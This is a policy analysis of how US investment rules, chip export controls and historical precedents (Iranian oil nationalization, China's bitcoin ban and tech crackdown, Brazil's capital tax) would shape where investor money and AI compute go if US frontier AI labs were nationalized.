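On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed a simpler and much harsher rule that would bar Americans from investing in a Chinese developer of any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Comments are due on December 7, so the final version may differ. In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for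 this administration. It presents them as evidence that competition with China will limit President Trump's willingness to make deals over technology.

These rules bind US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. They also cover foreign companies that US persons control. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, a US person may not knowingly direct a foreign investor's deal if the rules would forbid an American to make it. MGX could therefore buy into Moonshot from Abu Dhabi, but an American on its staff could not lead the deal. SoftBank's Japanese parent could also invest, but its American subsidiaries could not.

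The rules bind US pension funds but still leave them some room to invest. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the proposal would apply only above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The current rules also have an exception for publicly traded securities, on which the Treasury published more guidance in December 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act*, 2026). For AI development, the treatment of new listings matters far more than the treatment of ordinary trading, because buying shares in Moonshot's planned Hong Kong offering would fund the company, while buying Alibaba shares on an exchange would give Alibaba no new money.

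The US Department of the Treasury received about 100 outbound investment notifications in roughly 21 months, covering both chips and AI, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Nobody knows how many investors gave up on a deal instead of filing. Still, the low number suggests that a total ban would stop only a small flow of private American money compared with the $300 billion a year that a takeover might displace.

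### China's limits on foreign money

China also restricts incoming foreign investment. Its "negative list" names industries in which foreigners may own only part of a company, or none, and China has long capped foreign ownership of many online services at half. Chinese startups often avoided the cap by setting up an offshore company that controlled the Chinese business through contracts, and foreigners bought shares in the offshore company. Beijing can also review an investment on security grounds if it would give a foreigner control of an important technology.

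These rules treat a pension fund, Abu Dhabi and SoftBank alike as foreign investors, but officials might well prefer a Gulf fund to an American one. Moonshot has given up its offshore structure, so the easiest way for most foreigners to invest is through Hong Kong shares. They would own a small stake without control, and the company's government could later decide that it wants fewer foreign owners.

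### Buying the chips

Export controls apply to the chips, whoever paid for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls, and its newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in three groups, which include China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the list because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Labs in France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which are not on the list, can normally buy chips without a licence if they have no Chinese parent.

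American law can apply to a chip that has never been in the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips that a foreign factory makes with American software or machines, and practically every leading factory uses some. The November rule still covers these chips wherever in the world they are sent. It also lets the commerce secretary add countries to the licence list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Mistral can buy chips freely today, but Washington could change that quickly and without asking Congress.

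A Gulf fund that paid for its own chip design to get around the rules would still need a manufacturer, and manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. Building a new factory would not be easy either, because the United States also controls exports of chipmaking machines.

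Where the buyer has its headquarters can matter as much as where the data center is. In the five added countries, sellers do not need a licence to supply a company with American headquarters if they report the shipment. Amazon could put chips in Malaysia under this exemption, but a seller would need a licence to supply a Malaysian lab, even if all the lab's money came from American pension funds.

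Chinese developers have avoided some of the controls by renting chips in other countries. Sellers now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model, or less than 1 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Data centers that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Even if Moonshot raised another $5 billion in Hong Kong, it might not be able to rent enough chips to spend it on.

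The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury is therefore involved in both the investment rules and the chip rules, so officials would be more likely to use them together.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | US pension fund | Gulf state fund | SoftBank |
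|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA: in force, with no ban on investing in allied labs | A president could block its deals with foreign companies | A president could freeze whatever it holds in the US | Same as the Gulf fund, with more to lose |
| US outbound rules: in force for China, with a wider ban proposed | Bound, with exceptions for traded shares | Free, but its American staff may not direct a banned deal | Parent free; American subsidiaries bound |
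| China's limits: in force | Foreign investor | Foreign investor, perhaps a more welcome one | Foreign investor |
| Chip export controls: new rule in force since November 19 | Needs no licence itself, but the lab it backs may | Needs a licence for chips at home | Normally needs none for Japan, but does for the Gulf or Malaysia |

### Redwood Research's case that the labs could not leave

If officials threatened a takeover, a lab might try to move abroad first. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop the move and probably would. To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. Renting American computers from an office in Toronto would not be enough, because the government could still give orders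 to the cloud company.

Export controls would keep the chips in the country, because shipping a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the owner does not sell it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would stop most other transfers, including money, since any move abroad involves deals with foreigners. The president can use both without a vote in Congress. Smuggling would not work at this scale, because smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier lab would have to move millions.

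A lab could abandon its American assets and start again, but Redwood Research expects that it would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. It would lose its data centers, its American investors and its banks. Any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse the lab as a customer. The US government could also threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment if they supplied the lab.

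The argument is convincing on chips and money but weaker on model weights. Redwood Research assumes that moving weights would be illegal, but the November rule abolished their export classification, which the government had never enforced. IEEPA also excludes "information or informational materials" unless certain export laws already control them, and a lab could argue that weights qualify because they are a file of numbers. These gaps in the law may not help a lab much. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners in June with a letter to that company alone, under a 2018 export law that is still in force, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. It could presumably send a similar letter about weights on the day a lab announced its departure.

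Redwood Research also points out that blocking a lab's exit is legally easier than nationalizing it. The president cannot seize private property without Congress's consent, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have allowed a seizure have expired. A lab could therefore be blocked from leaving long before Congress passed a law to take it over.

### Why investors have more freedom than companies

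These limits would not necessarily trap investors. Redwood Research accepts that the measures probably would not prevent individuals from leaving with their private money. An investor who backs a new lab in Paris needs to move only money, which is one of the four things a departing company must move. The new lab can hire its own staff, buy new chips and train its own model, although it starts far behind.

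A large amount of capital could therefore move abroad even if the labs cannot. Investors could not fund a relocated Anthropic with its models and data centers intact, so they would have to fund a company that must repeat much of Anthropic's work. If Washington decided to use chip controls against that company, its investors would face the same controls as everyone else.

In between are cases where a company is new on paper but is effectively a relocated lab. Suppose the founders of a nationalized lab took their compensation to Abu Dhabi, hired 300 former colleagues and raised $50 billion from their old backers. Redwood Research expects a lab's departure to cause a public outcry and push the president into drastic action, and this plan might well do the same. By contrast, an American pension fund that bought a few more shares in Mistral would attract little attention.

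A natural reply to Redwood Research is that the US government has been rather relaxed about AI leaving the country. It has allowed large chip sales abroad, and American companies are helping to build huge data centers in the Gulf, so it might also let an AI company leave.

Redwood Research gives three reasons to treat chip sales differently from a lab's departure. Chip sales earn money for Nvidia and other American companies, while a departing lab takes its profits with it. Officials can defend the sales as a way to make the world rely on American technology, but they have no similar defense for losing a lab. They would also find it harder to bring a company back than to stop chip sales.

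These are good reasons to expect the government to block a lab's departure. They also suggest that it might tolerate American investment in foreign labs, which is more like a chip sale than a lab's departure. If investors put $10 billion into Mistral, the company would spend much of it on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's profits would stay in the United States. Mistral would still depend on American technology, and officials could restrict the next shipment if they changed their minds.

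The comparison might not hold after a takeover, though. A government that owned OpenAI would compete with Mistral and might want the same chips. Its reason for taking over the lab, such as fear of what the technology could do, would also apply to a powerful lab abroad. The relaxed attitude was already fading by autumn 2026, when the Treasury proposed its ban on Chinese AI investment and Commerce added five countries to its licence list.

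The COINS Act would do little to stop Americans from investing in Mistral. It covers investment in countries such as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, so the government would need IEEPA or a new law to block investment in France. A takeover would need a law anyway, and Congress could add a limit on foreign AI investment to the same bill. It could even make compliance with that limit a condition of compensation, although shareholders would surely sue.

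### Staff who want to work abroad

No general law stops an American AI researcher from taking a job in Paris. IEEPA protects ordinary travel and personal communication from presidential bans. Employees can take their skills to a new employer as long as they leave trade secrets behind, and California does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

A government lab would place tighter restrictions on departing staff. Those with security clearances could go to prison for revealing classified information, and they would have to be careful about what they told new employers for the rest of their careers. The restriction would cover secrets learned at the lab but would be hard to apply to a general sense of which experiments are worth trying. People who resigned before the government classified their work would have more freedom than those who stayed, which might encourage some to leave early.

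American export law also applies to foreign staff inside the United States. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An engineer from a restricted country may therefore need a licence to work on some advanced chip designs. The June directive applied a similar idea to AI models when it briefly covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

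The government could also restrict what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required US persons to get a licence before they helped Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some left their jobs as a result. A similar rule for AI training would be easy to direct at China but much harder to justify for a French company that American investors partly own. If the president froze a foreign lab's property under IEEPA, Americans generally could no longer work for it.

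Redwood Research thinks that what individuals remember is probably not enough for them to compete with the labs they left. Woodward and Rogoyski disagree. They compare AI to encryption, which the US government tried and failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s, and they expect experts to move to whichever countries offer the best pay and infrastructure. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. So some of the people a foreign lab would want might never come to the United States.

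Both could be right over different periods. A team that leaves without code or weights would be well behind for its first year or two, and Mistral is still behind after three. Encryption software runs on an ordinary laptop, but a frontier model needs a very large number of chips. Former staff with $10 billion and no chips could do little beyond publishing excellent research. Controls on people would therefore matter most in countries that can buy chips freely, such as France and Japan.

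### Leverage over the Gulf and allied countries

A Gulf government that wants to spend its compensation at home needs a US licence for the chips. American officials can attach conditions to that licence, such as security checks, an American operator or less cooperation with China. They can also require investment in the United States, which gives them a say in where the rest of the government's money goes. Redwood Research mentions one case in which the United States required reciprocal investment from a partner.

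Suppose an Emirati fund received $40 billion and wanted to spend it all on data centers in Abu Dhabi. If Washington allowed chip exports only on the condition that the fund match each dollar it spent at home with a dollar in the United States, the fund could spend only $20 billion in Abu Dhabi. The other $20 billion would pay for American data centers, some of which might serve the nationalized lab. The fund could refuse and spend the full $40 billion on buildings and power plants at home, but it would get no American chips.

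The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Singapore is now among the countries that need licences, so GIC and Temasek would have to consider these penalties if they wanted to build a lab at home. Buying shares in a European lab would be easier.

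Japan and France have a stronger position because they do not normally need licences and the United States depends on them too. For example, Japan makes machines and materials that chip factories cannot easily do without. President Biden's last chip rule would have given 18 close allies preferential access and capped sales to most other countries, including some allies. They objected, and his successor never enforced it.

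Allies are still exposed to US pressure. Redwood Research notes that the United States has threatened allies to get them to enforce chip controls against China, and has used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. It suggests that Washington could limit the diplomatic damage by targeting a company's leaders and its access to American cloud services. SoftBank would be particularly easy to pressure because, although it can buy chips for Japan without a licence, it owns a stake in OpenAI, plans a vast complex in Ohio and borrows from American banks. It would probably hesitate to fund a foreign rival that the US government wanted to stop.

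The leverage could shrink with use. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion drives countries to look for other suppliers, and that repeated coercion speeds this up. China is the main alternative supplier of AI chips. Abu Dhabi could threaten to buy Chinese chips if Washington asked for too much, but it would then risk losing the licences for the American chips its campus needs.

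## Where investors' money went after earlier takeovers and bans

The law limits where displaced money may go, but investors decide where to send it within those limits. Cases from other industries give some idea of how they choose. Iran took over a British company's oil fields in 1951, and many other governments did the same to Western oil companies in the 1970s. In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining and imposed harsh new rules on its own technology firms. Brazil took a milder step in 2008, when it began taxing foreign investors, but economists have measured the effects of that tax unusually carefully.

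### Oil after Iran's takeover in 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which became British Petroleum (BP) in 1954, got 82 percent of its crude oil from Iran between 1946 and 1950. After Iran nationalized the industry, its output fell from an average of 2.6 million tons a month in early 1951 to 470,000 tons in July. That month Kuwait produced a record 2.7 million tons, according to The Press' *Oilfields in Kuwait* (1951), up from a monthly average of 1.8 million in the first half of the year. This increase offset about two-fifths of the Iranian loss.

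Anglo-Iranian could react this fast because it already owned half of Kuwait's oil concession and 23.75 percent of Iraq's, as Bamberg explains in *British Petroleum and Global Oil 1950–1975*. Time's *Oil & Gas* reports that the company had replaced two-thirds of the lost oil by the time it published its annual report for 1950. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Middle Eastern production still grew by about 10 percent a year from 1951 to 1953, while Iran sold only 300 barrels abroad in the first year after the takeover.

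The company also needed refineries to replace the very large one it had lost at Abadan. It spent just under £75 million on new assets in 1953, about three-quarters of it on refineries in Aden, Australia, England and elsewhere in Britain, according to *William Fraser's Statement To AIOC Stockholders*, the chairman's report for that year. The largest item was £26.5 million for Aden. Builders started work there in November 1952, and the first tanker of Kuwaiti crude arrived in July 1954 (Yemen Times, *Aden Oil Refinery More Potential Accomplishments*, 2000), about three years after the company lost Abadan.

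Some of this spending would probably have happened anyway. Engineers Australia's *1946*, a history of postwar industry in Western Australia, attributes the refinery there partly to tension in the Middle East and partly to a general trend toward refining oil close to customers.

Anglo-Iranian paid for all this without compensation from Iran, by issuing bonds in January 1953, using past profits and running down its working capital. A settlement came only in 1954, when the company returned to Iran with 40 percent of a new consortium. Lenders backed the company even though it had just lost its main source of oil, presumably because it still had oil in Kuwait. SoftBank might find lenders less patient, since one of its loans requires it to put up more cash if its OpenAI shares lose much of their value.

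The company put much less money into places where it had never found oil. Within weeks of leaving Iran, its geologists began to rank such places worldwide, and by early 1952 Alaska was near the top of the list. Alaska then fell to the bottom because of the cold and a shortage of money. According to Petroleum News' *40 Years at Prudhoe Bay* (2008), BP's later Alaskan program cost $3 million a year, out of a worldwide budget of $10 million for exploring unproven areas. At the 1953 exchange rate, the company spent more than seven times that whole budget on the Aden refinery in a single year. BP drilled nine dry holes in Alaska, found a giant field in 1969, and waited until 1977 for a pipeline.

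Its search also led to Nigeria, where it struck oil in 1956, and Libya, where it did so in 1961. Both countries nationalized BP's fields in the 1970s. Losing Iran had evidently not made the company avoid every country where it risked another takeover, and some of the money it moved elsewhere went into fields that were later nationalized too.

### The North Sea and Alaska in the 1970s

In 1970 seven countries in the Middle East and Africa supplied BP with about 3.8 million barrels of oil a day, more than 90 percent of its total. By 1980 they supplied about half a million. Britain and the United States, which had supplied very little in 1970, were by then providing almost 1 million barrels a day, replacing a little under a third of the loss. Takeovers caused only part of that loss. BP was still getting 1.3 million barrels a day from Iran in 1977, four years after the state took control of production,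 and lost most of it in the revolution that followed.

Oil production in the safer countries rose sharply. Between 1970 and 1985 it grew by 2.6 million barrels a day in Britain, 1.5 million in Alaska and 0.8 million in Norway, according to Kemp, a Reuters columnist. OPEC, the exporters' group to which most of the nationalizing countries belonged, produced 52 percent of the world's oil in 1973 and 28 percent in 1985.

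The takeovers do not explain all of this, because BP found its Alaskan and North Sea oil in 1969 and 1970, before Libya became the first country to take its fields in December 1971. Kemp attributes the faster development of high-cost oil to surging prices. OPEC members' export revenue rose from $14 billion in 1970 to $116 billion in 1974, and prices that high would have drawn money to the North Sea even from companies that had lost nothing in the takeovers.

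The companies also bought oil that others had already found. MERIP's *Restructuring the World Energy Industry* (1984) describes how the largest ones greatly increased their control of American reserves, partly by exploring and partly by acquiring smaller firms. These acquisitions did not add to world supply. According to MERIP, the companies accepted higher costs in the United States because the government left them a much larger share of the revenue than OPEC governments did, and companies that produced in Alaska were among the most profitable in the country.

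Some money left the oil industry. Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores in the mid-1970s, and in 1979 Exxon paid more than $1 billion for Reliance Electric, which made electric motors. Most of the companies' spending seems to have stayed in the industry, though, since MERIP reports that most firms spent record amounts on exploration and production in 1981 and 1982.

Few AI investors have an alternative comparable to Anglo-Iranian's half share of Kuwait's oil. Google is the best example of one that does, because it could put money into its own models within weeks if the law still allowed private rivals. MGX has stakes in three frontier labs, but they are all American, so one law could take all of them. With few comparable labs elsewhere, MGX would have to start with something less developed, as oil companies did in Alaska, although it would surely need less than the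 18 years Alaska took to get a result. If the government stopped selling the best American models abroad, foreign labs could charge more for theirs, which might attract investors who had never owned a share of OpenAI. But some of these labs would need an American licence for their most important equipment, whereas oil companies could order drilling rigs for almost any friendly country.

### Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

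Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete, by making rapid guesses, to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record. The winner receives new bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the number of guesses all these machines make per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. The machines make up much of a miner's investment and work almost anywhere with electricity and an internet connection, so the location of the hashrate is a reasonable guide to where that investment went.

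China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the worldwide hashrate fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on June 27. About 70 percent of the network had gone offline, but by December 21 the hashrate was back to 194, almost the level before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a record 248.

The Centre estimates each country's share from the locations of miners in a few large pools, whose members combine their computing power and split the rewards. The table converts some of these shares into exahashes per second.

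| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 71 |
| China | 0 | 40 |
| Kazakhstan | 22 | 25 |
| Russia | 14 | 9 |
| Canada | 12 | 12 |
| All others | 31 | 31 |
| World | 121 | 188 |

The United States gained the most among the countries where mining was legal. The Centre suggests that miners came for cheap electricity, space for their machines and favorable state laws. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half of the American total. Mining in Kazakhstan grew at first, reaching 27 exahashes in October. Then the country's power grid began to fail, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued those who had not registered. This soon caused trouble for some miners who had left China because of its government.

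According to these figures, China accounted for 40 of the 67 exahashes added worldwide between August and January. Reported Chinese mining had dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 exahashes in September. The Centre doubts that anyone could build that many secret sites in a month. It thinks many miners probably never stopped, but used internet connections that made them appear to be abroad until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. They stayed small and scattered, and often used electricity from outside the public grid.

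The hidden miners also distort the figures for other countries. If 20 of the exahashes counted outside China in August had really come from machines in China, mining abroad would have grown from 101 to 148 exahashes by January, an increase of 47 rather than the 27 shown in the table. The Centre found persistently high shares in Germany and Ireland, where it knew of no significant mining, so errors of this kind clearly happened.

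The move also began before the ban. China's share fell from over 65 percent in April 2020 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to ForkLog's *Study*, and The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) makes the same point. The American hashrate grew by two-thirds between January and June 2021. Bitcoin's price roughly doubled between July and November, which gave miners everywhere a reason to buy new machines. The recovery therefore includes new investment as well as machines that left China, and nobody knows how many owners sold up instead of moving.

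Of the five cases, Bitcoin is probably the most misleading guide to how quickly AI investment would move. The miners kept their machines and could ship them abroad, whereas the government would own a nationalized lab's chips, and export controls would cover many new chips. Chips that a lab had ordered but not yet received are a closer match to the miners' machines, because Nvidia could sell them to another customer if the government cancelled the order, though it would sometimes need a licence.

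Frontier AI training would also be harder to hide than mining. A miner can hide a few hundred machines at a remote hydroelectric dam because the machines do not need to work together. A cluster that trains a frontier model puts tens of thousands of chips in one place and uses as much power as a city, so it would be hard to hide from the host government. A company could easily run an open-weight model in secret, but that would do little to replace a frontier lab.

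### Venture funding after China's measures against technology firms

China's campaign against its technology companies began in November 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments company. They fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021 and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi in July, days after it listed in New York. Later that month the government told companies tutoring children in school subjects to become nonprofits. This was close to expropriation for the tutoring companies' shareholders, although the state did not take ownership of the companies.

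Many people expected investors to move to India and Southeast Asia, and funding there rose greatly in 2021. The figures below are in billions of dollars, rounded from counts by Preqin (China), Bain (India), DealStreetAsia (Southeast Asia) and Crunchbase (world). These firms define deals differently, so the shares are approximate.

| Venture funding | 2020 | 2021 | Share of world, 2020 | Share of world, 2021 |
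|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87 | 131 | 26% | 20% |
| India | 10 | 39 | 3% | 6% |
| Southeast Asia | 9 | 26 | 3% | 4% |
| World | 335 | 643 | | |

Funding in China rose by half in the year of the crackdown, but investors were putting money into startups almost everywhere. Interest rates were very low and technology shares were expensive. To adjust for this boom, we can compare what each place received with what it would have received if it had kept its 2020 share of the world total. China would have received about $167 billion, $36 billion more than it did. India received about $20 billion more than it would have at its 2020 share, and Southeast Asia about $8 billion more.

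If all of that extra money came from China, investors diverted $28 billion, or a little over three-quarters of China's shortfall. That is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower, because India had its own reasons to attract investors, such as the spread of digital payments and the first big stock market debuts of its startups. Some investors who gave up on China may also have moved their money to American companies, which took a large part of the boom.

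The extra share did not last. Worldwide funding fell to about $445 billion in 2022 and $285 billion in 2023. In 2023 India received about $10 billion and Southeast Asia about $8 billion, each near 3 percent of the world total, as before the crackdown. Any diversion from China was either temporary or too small to notice once the boom was over.

A lot of money seems to have moved between industries within China. Investors backed fewer consumer internet companies and more makers of chips, robots and medicines, which the government wanted to encourage. Foreign investors were more cautious. In August 2021 Masayoshi Son said SoftBank would hold off on new Chinese investments until the rules became clearer. SoftBank kept investing in India, as it had for years, so even for a single investor it is hard to tell how much of that money would otherwise have gone to China.

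If the United States nationalized a frontier lab, general growth in AI funding could also easily be mistaken for money leaving the country. In a year when AI funding doubled, Mistral would raise more even if no investor had moved money out of the United States. Its share of worldwide AI funding would be better evidence of a shift than the amount it raised, and it would take two or three years to learn whether the increase lasted.

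India and Southeast Asia had thousands of startups that could take money quickly, but any money that investors diverted to them in 2021 was less than a tenth of the $300 billion a year that a takeover of American labs might displace. There are far fewer foreign labs, though each could spend much more than an ordinary startup.

### Brazil's taxes on foreign investors

Brazil is the only one of the five cases in which researchers compared individual countries' gains and losses with a model of what investors would otherwise have done. *Bubble Thy Neighbor* (Forbes, Fratzscher and colleagues, 2012) studied a tax foreigners paid when they bought Brazilian bonds or shares. Brazil wanted to slow the inflow of foreign money, which was pushing up its currency. It taxed bond purchases at 1.5 percent in March 2008 and dropped the tax that October, during the financial crisis. In October 2009 it taxed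 both bonds and shares at 2 percent, and a year later it raised the rate on bonds to 4 and then 6 percent.

Before they looked at any data, the researchers interviewed 15 groups of investors. Most treated the tax as a cost of doing business, but some saw it as a sign that the government was hostile to them or incompetent. A 6 percent tax would wipe out the profit of a bond investor who expected to earn 6 percent. A share investor who expected 10 to 15 percent called the 2 percent tax a rounding error. Managers of hedge funds, which can hold almost anything, rarely talked of moving money to another country and would instead sell and keep the cash. Managers of emerging-market mutual funds were more likely to buy something else, since their clients had paid them to invest in countries like Brazil.

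The main data covered mutual funds from January 2006 to July 2011. Forbes and colleagues estimated how the share of each fund group's money in each of 21 countries changed in the three months starting with a change in the tax. They allowed for changes in the country's weight in the fund's benchmark, the index that a manager tries to beat, and for other influences such as interest rates and market risk. In the main estimate, each percentage point of tax lowered Brazil's share by 0.036 percentage points a month. A 6 percent tax therefore lowered it by about 0.22 points a month, or roughly 0.65 points over three months. The funds had about 18 percent of their money in Brazil.

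That is a small change in percentage terms, but the funds were large. Forbes and colleagues estimate that without the 6 percent tax, foreigners would have held another $28 billion to $32 billion of Brazilian bonds and shares. Such investment totaled $71 billion in 2010. More than half of the additional money would have come from share funds, even though the tax fell mainly on bonds. Share funds cut back even in response to tax changes that could not have affected them. The researchers conclude that investors reacted largely to what they inferred from the tax about future policy.

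On average, other countries neither gained nor lost a significant amount. But when the researchers grouped countries by the reasons investors had given in the interviews, they found large gains in some groups and large losses in others.

Investment rose in countries that, like Brazil, benefited from Chinese growth, mainly exporters of raw materials and Asian manufacturers such as South Korea. Latin American countries seemed to gain when the researchers tested them alone, but the effect disappeared in a test that allowed for the other groups. Large markets had no clear gain. Countries that investors thought might copy Brazil's controls lost investment. Some had recently introduced controls of their own, and others had long had them.

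Under the 6 percent tax, the countries linked to China had an estimated $36 billion to $49 billion more foreign investment in shares, and the countries that might copy Brazil had $19 billion to $52 billion less. Both estimates assume that only global emerging-market share funds moved money. Those funds took $6 billion to $10 billion out of Brazil. If the figures are right, investors' fear that other countries would copy Brazil moved at least about twice as much money as the tax itself did.

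Forbes and colleagues warn against relying much on these amounts, which rest on several strong assumptions. Some countries also belonged to both groups. The directions are more trustworthy. A later version of the study, Fratzscher, Kostka and colleagues' *Bubble thy neighbour* (2016), extended the data to 2013 and reached the same conclusions. Brazil repealed the bond tax in June 2013, as Short reported in *Return of the hot money?* (2013).

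These data cannot show whether money left emerging markets altogether. A mutual fund has to follow its mandate, so money it takes out of Brazil will usually end up in a similar country. Less than half of the data include cash holdings, and those show no sign that funds held more cash after a tax increase. The data also leave out hedge funds, banks and companies that build factories abroad.

Mutual funds with an AI mandate might behave similarly. An investor who owned Anthropic to profit from the spread of AI could look for another company that benefits from it, which might be a Korean memory-chip maker rather than another lab. The losses could also spread to countries that had not nationalized their labs. If investors thought South Korea might follow Washington and take control of its own AI developers, they could avoid Korean labs, even though governments heavily involved in AI also tend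 to subsidize it.

A takeover would be a much stronger signal than a 6 percent tax, which investors could wait out. AI investors would also have far fewer alternatives. A fund manager who sold Brazilian shares could buy thousands of others the same afternoon.

### What each case can show

The table compares the cases on the questions that matter for AI. The evidence about money leaving the industry is weak in every case, because money that leaves is much harder to trace than money that stays.

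| Case | Where the money or machines went | How fast | What left the industry | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian after 1951 | Fields it already owned, then new refineries | Weeks for oil, three years for refineries | Apparently little | Google and other companies with their own models |
| Oil companies in the 1970s | North Sea, Alaska, smaller American firms | Five to ten years | Some, to shops and electric motors | Large owners that receive cash or profits to reinvest |
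| Bitcoin miners | United States, Kazakhstan, hidden sites in China | Six months | Unknown | Chips ordered but not delivered |
| Venture investors in China | Other Chinese industries, perhaps India and Southeast Asia | Within a year, then reversed | Unknown | Venture funds and SoftBank |
| Funds in Brazil | Similar countries that seemed less likely to copy it | About three months | Mandates kept it low | Mutual funds that hold AI shares |

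The cases probably make investors look more committed to an industry than they are. An oil company with geologists and tankers, or a bitcoin miner with machines that can only mine, could not easily switch to another business. Amazon, HUMAIN and MGX are similarly tied to AI, but the pension funds and private savers who bought Anthropic's shares in November are not. The hedge fund managers who said they would sell Brazilian assets and keep the cash may be a better guide to what those investors would do, though that evidence is just a few interviews about a small tax.

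None of the governments paid investors the full market value of what they lost, promptly and in cash. Anglo-Iranian waited three years for a settlement, and the governments that paid for oil fields in the 1970s usually based the price on the accounting value of the equipment. China's miners and tutoring companies got nothing. Brazil took no property, so it had nothing to pay for. The cases are therefore some evidence of how investors act when they have suffered a loss and are looking for a safer place for their next investment. They are almost no guide to what Anthropic's shareholders would do with $1.5 trillion, the payment that could send the most money abroad.

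## Whether global frontier compute would shrink or move

If investors withdrew from AI, the world's stock of AI chips would not shrink at once. Chipmakers take orders months ahead and their factories take years to build, so in the short run they produce about the same number of chips regardless of who is buying. If a takeover drove some buyers away, the price of computing would fall first and other buyers would get the chips. The total would fall only later, if lower prices led chipmakers and data center developers to build less than planned.

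### Chip supply and prices

An AI chip combines a processor with very fast memory in one package, so a shortage of processors, memory or packaging holds up production. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, described an increasingly strained supply chain in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Six months later, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that demand still exceeded supply.

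Output can still grow quickly when suppliers have prepared for it. Broadcom, which ships Google's AI chips (called TPUs), delivered about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also faster, so the total computing power delivered doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. This unit compares a chip's peak speed with an H100's (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026), so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

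The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause, because both were buying computing power faster than the industry could add it. If a takeover reduced their demand, the price would probably fall part of the way back. Suppose the world has 100 chips and buyers want 110 at the current price. If a lab that wanted 15 withdraws, buyers want only 95, and owners cut the price until someone rents the other five. All 100 chips stay in use. Bitcoin's computing power similarly recovered within months of China's mining ban.

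The new users might not train frontier models, though. Meta could use the chips to choose which posts people see on Instagram, and a drug company could use them to model proteins. Frontier compute could therefore shrink while the total number of chips in use stayed the same.

Some of the chips could also go to China. The US policy for licensing exports of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, requires evidence that sales to China will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. If American labs ordered less, exporters could meet that condition more easily.

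Chipmakers would cut production only after prices had fallen a long way. For example, if a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, the maker would lose a third of its profit if the price fell to $30,000, but it would still have no reason to stop making the chip. A company deciding in 2027 whether to build a new factory for 2030, however, has to guess what chips will sell for then, and would be less likely to build it if it expected weak demand. Data center developers would finish most half-built sites, where they have already spent the money, and cancel some where construction hasn't started. The effect on the world's computing power might take two or three years to appear, but this is a guess, because the AI boom has not yet included a large fall in demand.

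A later takeover would affect production more. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. After two and a half years, they have 40 percent. Other buyers could absorb 20 percent of the world's chips much more easily than 40 percent.

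### Where the computing power is

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and a few American technology companies own most of the chips.

| Group | Share of AI compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 percent | Chips acquired since 2022 |
| China | about 10 percent | Chips acquired since 2022, including Chinese ones |
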